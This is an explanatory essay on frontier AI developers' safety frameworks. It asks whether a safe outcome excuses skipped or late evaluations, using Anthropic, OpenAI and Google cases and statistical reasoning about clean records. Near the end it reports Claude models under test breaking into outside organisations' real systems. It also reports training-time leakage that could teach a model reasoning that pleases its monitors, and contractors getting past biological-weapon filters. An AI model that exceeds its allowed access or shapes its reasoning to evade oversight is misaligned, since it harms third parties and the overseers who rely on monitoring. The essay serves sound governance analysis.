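# Whether safe outcomes excuse skipped or late AI safety procedures

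## What AI developers' safety procedures require

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing those models and acting on the results. The rules set deadlines and standards, and developers sometimes miss them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the public log of changes to its framework. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It used the extra days to improve the tests and judged that the delay posed minimal risk.

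The no-harm defence is the claim that a safe outcome excuses a missed or late step, or makes it matter little. It risks outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the people who made it knew at the time. How far the defence works depends on what the step was for.

### One release, in order

Developers' safety frameworks differ in wording but share most of their parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists among them a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development, and oversight from inside and outside the company. OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a convenient example because the company announced several stages of the process as it reached them.

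A release begins with evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer runs them to judge the model's risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability. Two basic techniques are to let the model reason step by step before it answers and to take the best of several attempts. Testers who omit them may rate a model as weaker than its users will later find it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with regulators in mind, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. Executives are the first to rely on the evaluations, when they decide whether to go ahead with the release.

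The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly adds to existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, that could be a model that uses tools to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

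This comparison takes judgement because the tests measure the danger only indirectly. A low score can help to rule out a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it, so OpenAI then looks to slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. This took weeks for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

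OpenAI has at times treated a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule that out. This creates a safety margin, the distance between the tested or permitted state and the point where danger begins. Google DeepMind (2025; framework at version 3.1 since 17 April 2026) keeps a margin differently, by applying some safeguards before a model reaches the thresholds.

A safeguard is a measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter against misuse or tighter security around the model's files. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High threshold must have effective safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level. Critical is therefore a costly threshold, meaning that following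 the framework there would cause a large loss, such as a delayed release or a halted training run. Safeguards also take computing power when there is no halt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The people who depend on these safeguards include anyone whose bank or hospital runs software that the model could attack.

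A model can do damage before its release. Developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and this internal deployment needs its own checks. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (the pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the danger that a model inside an AI company tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

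Someone must then approve the decision to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk assessments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, usually learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the assessment themselves if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable anyway. This review puts the evidence before people who did not produce it and who are accountable for the decision.

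Developers then publish a system card, also called a model card, with the model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out with Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding, and covered the protections that the company had strengthened. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It promises a report every three to six months rather than one per release, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues from numbered claims, each with a stated strength, for instance that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know of is "very unlikely". It concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outside researchers, customers and governments rely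 on such documents because few of them can run the tests themselves.

Test results also become outdated, because further training, new tools and better prompting can all increase what a released model can do. Developers therefore promise to reassess their models at regular intervals, which limits how far a model can change before anyone measures it again. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The deadline Anthropic missed in 2024 was for this kind of reassessment. In the update that disclosed the delay, the company lengthened the interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed elicitation.

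### Lapses, breaches and steps nobody promised

A lapse occurs when a developer skips a promised procedural step, does it late or does it below the promised standard. Anthropic's three-day delay was a lapse. A substantive breach occurs when a developer goes ahead with a model whose risk or safeguards fail the framework's standard. OpenAI would have committed a substantive breach if it had released Astra with protections too weak for a Critical model, even if it had completed every test on time and obtained every signature.

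A developer can commit a lapse without a breach, or the reverse. But a lapse can conceal a breach, because the missing test might have revealed it. Neither has to cause an accident or even a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not.

Under its own policy, Anthropic commissions an outside party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a safe outcome would not show such a reviewer that a developer had complied.

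A single verb can determine whether a developer has promised a step. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, so releasing a model without that input does not violate the framework. Developers can also withdraw promises. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, though it did not lower any safeguard already in place. The current policy keeps narrower promises, including one to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Outside such cases, a decision not to pause may be unwise, but it no longer breaks the policy.

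A September 2026 dispute over British testing is harder to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has typically tested leading models before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarised a Financial Times story that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute while giving similar American organisations access. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

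Under Anthropic's framework, this was not a lapse. The version in force provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" but does not require any testing by the UK institute. It requires outside review only of risk reports, not releases, and only when the trust asks for it or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. This would be a lapse if Anthropic had promised the testing elsewhere, for example in an agreement with the institute.

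Later events suggest that the institute's access depended little on any commitment by the developers. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico account cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By 12 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story that appears in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of future access, but *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

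With Mythos 5.1, the institute lost the same evidence it would have lost through a lapse. But Anthropic had broken no rule in its framework, so it had no lapse to excuse. A critic would have to argue that Anthropic should have promised to follow the custom, or followed it without a promise.

### Which promises have legal force

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. When a law such as California's SB 53 sets its own definitions and thresholds, the company addresses them in separate compliance documents.

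OpenAI makes its promises in two documents. The Preparedness Framework, version 2 of April 2025, sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is meant to meet legal requirements from SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, carries civil penalties. Developers can follow the EU code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

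The governance framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI promises to assess models before deployment, document the results, and review the framework at least once every 12 months. If a review finds a failure to follow the European code, OpenAI promises to draw up and carry out a remediation plan. A single late evaluation could therefore break both a voluntary promise under the Preparedness Framework and a legal duty under the governance framework.

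## Four forms of the "no harm done" defence

When a developer says that a lapse did no harm, it may be making any of four claims. The minimal-risk claim is that nothing bad happened, or that the risk was tiny. The no-difference claim is that the missing step would not have changed the decision. The later-confirmation claim is that the developer did or reported the step afterwards and the model proved safe. The improvement claim is that departing from the rule made the work better. Each claim needs different evidence, so evidence that proves one may not support another.

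In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed four ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the rules, including the three-day delay, and defended them on several of these grounds.

| Requirement | What Anthropic did | Its reason | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Finished a round three days late | The extra time improved elicitation | Clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months |
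| Set placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Changed the tasks without amending the policy | The new tasks were a stronger test of the same standard, work that takes an expert 2–8 hours | Removed the ambiguity about whether this needed an amendment |
| Thorough elicitation | Left basic techniques out of some evaluations | The risk of badly underrating the model was low | Began to track such gaps systematically |
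| A "6x scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the model between tests | Did not design its tests in one domain to establish the buffer | No technique could predict the buffer with confidence, and abilities were growing fairly smoothly | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic judged that all four posed "minimal risk to the safety of our models". It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track its compliance. Anthropic's shorter account, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, describes the late tests and the confusion over changed tasks as "procedural issues". The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would probably not have learned of the shortfalls otherwise. But Anthropic itself judged how much risk it had added by missing the steps.

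### How much the developer admits

A developer that finishes a test three days late could deny the lapse, perhaps by arguing that the interval ran from the end of the last test, not its start. It could offer a justification, admitting that it missed the deadline but arguing that it was right to do so. It could offer an excuse, admitting that the delay was wrong but arguing that the developer was not to blame because a power cut stopped the test. Or it could offer what lawyers call mitigation, accepting the blame but asking for a lighter penalty because it owned up at once or because the delay did little damage.

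A safe outcome by itself helps mainly with mitigation. It does not support a denial, because it cannot show that no rule applied. It does not support an excuse in this narrow sense, because it does not explain why the developer missed the step. It also cannot justify the choice, because the developer did not know the outcome when making it.

Denials are common, and they can look like no-harm defences because developers often offer both together. Gallagher collects several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to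 a model designed for coding. OpenAI called its own rule "ambiguous" when critics said that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without a required safeguard. A developer needs no other defence if its reading of the rule is correct, but otherwise it still has to answer for a lapse or a substantive breach.

Anthropic's explanation of the changed autonomy tasks is partly a denial and partly a justification. The company wrote that the old policy "could be interpreted" as requiring an amendment, but did not admit that it required one. It then argued that the new tasks were better, which would be a reason to change them whether or not an amendment was required.

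### The risk was minimal

A careful developer would rest the minimal-risk claim on what it knew at the time and use the safe outcome only as support:

1. The purpose of the step is to keep the risk of serious harm low.
2. From what the developer knew at the time, leaving out the step added very little risk.
3. Nothing that happened afterwards contradicts that estimate.
4. The seriousness of a lapse depends on how much risk it adds.

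Conclusion: the lapse was not serious.

This argument depends on the premise that the developer had good grounds for its low estimate of the risk. Without that premise, a developer that was merely lucky could make the same argument. Good grounds can be hard to supply because many of the steps in a safety framework measure risk. A developer that skips one of those steps has less basis for calling the risk minimal and needs other evidence.

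Anthropic had some evidence for the scaling buffer. It argued that abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, which would make a sudden jump between tests unlikely. It could know this without the missing measurement. It limited the argument to the present and conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later. Its case on elicitation was weaker. It said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but a test run without certain techniques cannot show how much those techniques would have added. Running a sample of tests with and without the techniques would have given better evidence, but Anthropic's review did not include such a comparison.

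Suppose a developer forgets to retest an old, small model that it has not changed since the last test. It has just tested a much stronger successor with full elicitation, and the successor scored far below every capability threshold. The minimal-risk claim succeeds because the developer has good reason to think the old model is safe. Now suppose the developer skips the only test of whether its largest model yet can help make biological weapons, releases the model, and points out six months later that nobody has used it in an attack. The claim fails even if the model is harmless, because the developer had no basis for estimating the risk when it released the model.

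When the claim succeeds, it is a reason for leniency. It does not show that the developer was right to skip the step, since doing it might have taken almost no time or effort.

### The step would have changed nothing

The no-difference claim concerns the decision:

1. The purpose of the step was to inform a particular decision.
2. Whatever result the step could realistically have produced, the framework would have called for the same decision.
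3. Evidence that could not have changed a decision would not have made it safer.

Conclusion: leaving out the step did not make the decision less safe.

Decision theorists make a similar point about the value of information. If no possible result of a test would change what someone does, the test is worth nothing to them for that choice.

The no-difference claim depends on its premise about possible results, which must cover every result the developer could realistically have got, including the bad ones, not only the one it expected or later obtained. Anthropic wrote that standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better model performance", which is half of what such a claim needs. The other half is the model's distance from the threshold, because a slight gain is unimportant if the model is far below it but could take the model over if it is just below.

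Suppose a developer assumes from the start that its new model has reached the High threshold, applies every safeguard for that level, and rules out the Critical threshold on time. If a late test could show only whether the model was High or below, the framework would have required no further protection on any result, so the claim succeeds. Now suppose executives would have kept to a fixed launch date whatever the tests showed. They could truthfully say that the missing test would have changed nothing, but this is no defence, because the framework might have required a delay that they would have refused. The premise therefore has to be about what the framework would have required, not what the company would have done.

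The claim also covers only the decision the developer has in mind. A hospital choosing whether to use a model may rely on its system card, so the developer cannot excuse a missing card by showing that its own executives had already seen the results.

### The step came later and confirmed that the model was safe

A developer that has since caught up can argue as follows:

1. The developer promised the step in order to establish whether the model was safe enough to release.
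2. It has now done the step to the promised standard, on the same model that it released.
3. The result shows that the model was safe enough at the time of release.
4. Nobody needed the result in the meantime.

Conclusion: the developer has made good the lapse.

This defence depends on the premise that nobody needed the result earlier. That premise is more plausible if the developer tested on time and only published late, because the people who approved the release already had the evidence. Google took roughly this position over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

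Google released that model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April it said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental" and a card would follow at the production launch. TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added details of specific evaluations. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

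In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that Google called any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". It planned to publish a fuller report once per model family. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the thin, late model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Under the second explanation, only the report was late, but outsiders had just Google's word that it had finished the tests before the release.

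On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model. They based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after release.

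Google has a fair argument on the lateness of the card, because the signatories pledged to "publicly report" abilities and risks without setting a date. Its argument on outside testing is weaker. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke the spirit of a pledge to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly broke another to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing. Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about this in April. The later-confirmation claim may cover Google's internal tests, if they did come before the release, but not the institute's tests, which came too late to inform it.

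Like Google, OpenAI published a safety report late and answered that it had tested rigorously beforehand. The report covered Deep Research, a tool OpenAI released in February 2025, and came out 22 days late.

A late report is harder to tell from a late test in the case of the updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model reasons for longer about hard problems. On 12 February 2026 Google gave subscribers to its top plan what it called a "major upgrade". Its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, but no safety results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was then in force, called for a further risk assessment if a new version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", though Google did not have to repeat steps if an earlier assessment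 was still appropriate.

When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. This reply was a denial, backed by something close to a no-difference claim. Gallagher reports that Google then added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was "safe to launch".

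A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that the upgraded Deep Think had been a configuration of this new model. By his account, Google corrected its first statement, now saying that the framework had not required more testing but that it had done some anyway and would publish it.

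The results supported Google's verdict. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model's card, reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think. The model reached none of the framework's capability thresholds. In cybersecurity it passed an alert threshold, a lower level that gives early warning, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

The same card makes the first reply hard to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so most of the jump seems to have come from the new model, not longer reasoning. Google also found changes relevant to safety. The model's average score on a set of AI research tasks, adjusted for human performance, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. Neither result reached an alert threshold, but Google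 could not have learned this from tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a better no-difference argument while people still believed that Deep Think ran on the older model. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get similar ability from existing models, so developers should measure what a model can do at high spending from the start. If Google had done that with Gemini 3 Pro, a mode that only added computing power would have posed little new risk, but the argument does not extend to a new model.

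Google's earlier practice also suggests that it regarded Deep Think as worth separate attention. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* in August 2025, and later that year it held back the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think for further safety tests, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted. In April 2026, Google revised its rules to make it easier to see when it reassesses new models, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

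It remains unclear whether Google had its results by 12 February. If it did, the people who approved the launch had the information they needed, and Google published it a week late. If it did not, Google released the model based on tests of a weaker one.

A developer would have a good later-confirmation claim if it finished every test, gave the full results to its board and a government tester before the launch, and then published the card two days late because its website failed. If it let the public download a model on Monday and tested it on Friday, the claim would be bad even if it passed, because the developer could not have recalled the copies if the model had failed. A developer cannot make the claim until it has completed the late procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project alleged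 in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

### The departure improved the work

The improvement claim is the most ambitious, because a developer that proves it has a justification and does not need to ask for leniency:

1. The rule exists to serve a purpose, such as an accurate measurement of risk.
2. In this case the departure served that purpose better than anything the developer could have done within the rule.
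3. The developer departed from the rule for that reason, and no further than it had to.
4. When the letter of a rule conflicts with its purpose, the developer should follow the purpose.

Conclusion: the developer was right to depart from the rule.

This defence depends mainly on how the result compares with what the developer could have done within the rule. Anthropic compared its late tests with the rushed ones it would have needed to meet the deadline, and the delay looks sensible on that comparison. But it had known the date for three months and might have finished the same tests on time by starting a few days earlier. It could perhaps also have amended the policy when it changed the autonomy tasks. The improvement claim is a stronger justification for using better tasks than for not amending the policy.

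The case for leniency is still serious. A rushed test can do more damage than a late one, because people rely on its result until the next test. As an invented example, suppose a model already in use has become dangerous since its last test. A rushed test on day 90 would miss the danger 30% of the time, and the next test is not due until day 180. On average, the danger would then go unnoticed for another 27 days (30% of 90). If testers took three more days and cut the chance of a miss to 10%, the average would fall to about 12 days (the three days of delay plus 10% of the remaining 87). The delay would be worthwhile even if it only cut the chance of a miss from 30% to 27%.

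Strict deadlines can also misdirect effort. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, welcomed the end of some old requirements that he felt "were distorting our safety efforts". If a company punishes every late test but never checks the quality of the tests, its staff will learn to meet deadlines with poor ones.

This reasoning suits periodic retesting of a model that people already use, as in Anthropic's case. It does not suit a test before release, where the need for careful work is a reason to postpone the release along with the test. The developer then gets the better measurement without exposing anyone to an untested model.

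Suppose that on the last day before a retest is due, engineers find a software fault that has made the model look weaker than it is. They tell the board that day, leave the model's users and tools unchanged, and spend three days repairing the test. The delay serves the purpose of the deadline better than running the faulty test on time would have. Suppose instead that a model does badly on a required safety test, and the team replaces the test with one it considers more realistic, which the model passes. The team may sincerely believe that the new test is better, but it has not compared the two tests on other models, and it had a strong motive to prefer the one that the model passed. A developer can avoid much of the suspicion that it chose a test to get a pass by recording the change and its reasons before it sees any results.

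## What a safe outcome shows about the risk taken

A developer that skipped a step often has no late test to cite, only the absence of bad news. If six months pass after release without a known attack using the model, the developer may take this as a sign that the risk was small all along. This is some evidence, because a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to cause visible harm. Its strength depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause harm in that time, and how likely anyone would have been to notice. A rough calculation shows that this evidence is often weak.

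### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a developer has skipped the same check at 30 releases, and none of them led to serious harm. Assume that every release had the same unknown chance of causing such harm, and that the outcome of one release did not affect the others. If that chance was 5%, all 30 releases would still turn out safe about 21% of the time (0.95^30), and if it was 10%, they would do so about 4% of the time.

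After n trials without harm, statisticians commonly reject any rate of harm that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, p, is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

For 30 harmless releases, the bound is 3/30, or 10%, so the record is compatible with a serious accident in one release out of ten. It is also compatible with no risk at all, so it does not show that the developer was reckless. But a developer that estimates the risk at one in a thousand needs other evidence, because a clean record would support that figure by itself only after about 3,000 releases. Even one in a thousand may be too high for harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.

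Only the releases with a lapse count as trials. A developer that has released 30 models and skipped the check for five of them has five trials, so the upper bound is 45%. (The shortcut gives 60% because it is inaccurate for small numbers of trials.) After a single lapse the bound is 95%, so one safe outcome rules out only risks above 95%.

The assumptions also make the developer's record look more reassuring than it is. Successive models share training methods and safeguards, so 30 releases may contain much less information than 30 independent trials. The models also become more capable. If only the last three of the 30 could have helped anyone do serious damage, the first 27 safe outcomes are weak evidence about the current danger, and the bound from the last three is 63%.

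Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they took up the question because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which means fewer than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

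They consider an observer who starts with no firm view of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. For that observer, the chance that the program will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so an observer who wants even odds that the program will survive another billion hours must first watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

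Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence such as good engineering practice and the history of faults that testers had found and fixed. They concluded that combining all the evidence helps but is not enough to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, contains a similar concession that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

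AI developers do not promise one failure in a billion hours, and a clean record can be enough to support a modest target, but the formula still applies to them. Someone who knew only that a model had gone six months without a disaster would give it only an even chance of another six. Hardly anyone is that pessimistic about a chatbot, and rightly so, because people have other evidence, such as what it can do and how it performed in tests. A skipped check would have added to that evidence, and six months without a disaster cannot replace what it would have shown.

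### Six quiet months after one skipped check

Most developers that offer a no-harm defence are defending one lapse, not 30. A worked example shows how much a period without harm after a single lapse should change an estimate of the risk.

Suppose the skipped check had a 2% chance of revealing a serious fault in the model, and that such a fault would come to light within six months 20% of the time. In 1,000 such releases, 20 would have a fault that the check would have found. Four of those faults would come to light within six months, leaving 996 releases without trouble, 16 of which have a hidden fault. Six months without trouble therefore lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 2% to about 1.6%.

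This applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from new evidence. If q is the chance of a fault at the start and s is the chance that a fault, if there is one, would have shown by now, the chance of a hidden fault after a quiet period is q(1 − s)/(1 − qs). This chance falls slowly as the quiet period gets longer. If a fault has the same 20% chance of showing in every half-year, two quiet years lower the risk to 0.8%, and it takes nearly seven years to reach 0.1%.

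The 1.6% is the model's risk after six months, but the developer decided to release it when the risk was 2%. A developer may reply that the quiet period shows the 2% estimate was too high from the start. This is a fair point in principle, and we can test it with the same numbers.

Suppose a critic puts the original chance of a fault at 20% and the developer puts it at 2%. Six quiet months had a 96% chance under the critic's estimate and a 99.6% chance under the developer's. Because both estimates made quiet very likely, a neutral judge who began by giving them equal credence would end up at only 51 to 49 in the developer's favour. In a dispute such as the one in February 2026 over the safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, months without a known attack would be weak evidence of which side had been right about the danger.

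A quiet period can be strong evidence that there is no fault when s, the chance that a fault would show itself, is high. For that to happen, someone has to use the model in a way that triggers the fault, harm has to follow within the period, and somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the model. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, s is 73%, and a quiet period would reduce a 2% risk to about 0.5%. If the chance of noticing and tracing the harm is only 10%, s drops to 8% and the risk falls only to 1.8%.

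Suppose a popular coding model has a fault that makes it delete users' files. Millions of people use the model every day, and those affected would lose their work at once and complain in public, so a week without complaints would be good evidence that the fault is absent or very rare. A fault that lets a user get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon would be much harder to detect. Few people would try, a weapon could take years to make, and investigators might never learn which tools its makers had used. Developers write safety frameworks mainly for dangers of this second kind, for which a year without a known incident is much weaker evidence of safety than a week without complaints is for the coding model.

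### When "no harm" means "none found"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discloses a case with wide exposure and almost no detection for most of a year. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The commentator thezvi (2026) gives the same figures in *Anthropic Risk Report* and remarks that such mistakes often last this long and reach this scale.

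The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap's simple cause. A marker meant for internal traffic switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. During those eleven months, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no misuse on the platforms, but the statement would have been nearly worthless because the company had no working means of noticing any.

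Anthropic then got much better evidence by going back to the raw transcripts. Its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read those 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

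The weakest part of this review is the sample of red-teaming transcripts. By the rule of three, 30 harmless transcripts are compatible with misuse in up to a tenth of the group they came from. An attacker would also have been hardest to spot in that group, because their requests would have looked like ordinary work. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The search still makes widespread misuse unlikely, and it is far better evidence than the earlier absence of reported misuse.

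Anthropic also drew a less reassuring conclusion, writing that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Both conclusions can be right, because the transcripts are evidence about what contractors did during this one gap, while the eleven months it lasted are evidence about how quickly Anthropic notices gaps. A company that usually catches such mistakes within weeks would rarely leave one open for most of a year, so the discovery should lower anyone's confidence that Anthropic has caught the rest. In its previous Risk Report, published in February while the gap was open, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from its original rating of very low.

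The same platforms had another failure, which Anthropic learned of only through an outsider's tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

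Developers can also wrongly believe they have fixed a known fault. Anthropic tries to keep its models' written reasoning out of grading during training, because a model that learns to write reasoning that pleases the grader becomes harder to monitor. According to the Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, the company had believed it had removed almost all sources of this leakage, "only to discover additional sources". It now estimates that the leak affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview.

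### Incidents that took months to find

Anthropic looked for harm in the contractor case and found none. It searched its cybersecurity tests for incidents twice, and the first search missed one. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

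Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only incidents. There was a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts that its search had missed, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. For about seven months, Anthropic could have said in good faith that it knew of no harm from that test, although the model had broken into other parties' systems.

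The first search was large but missed an incident because it lay outside the transcripts covered. Anthropic therefore expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

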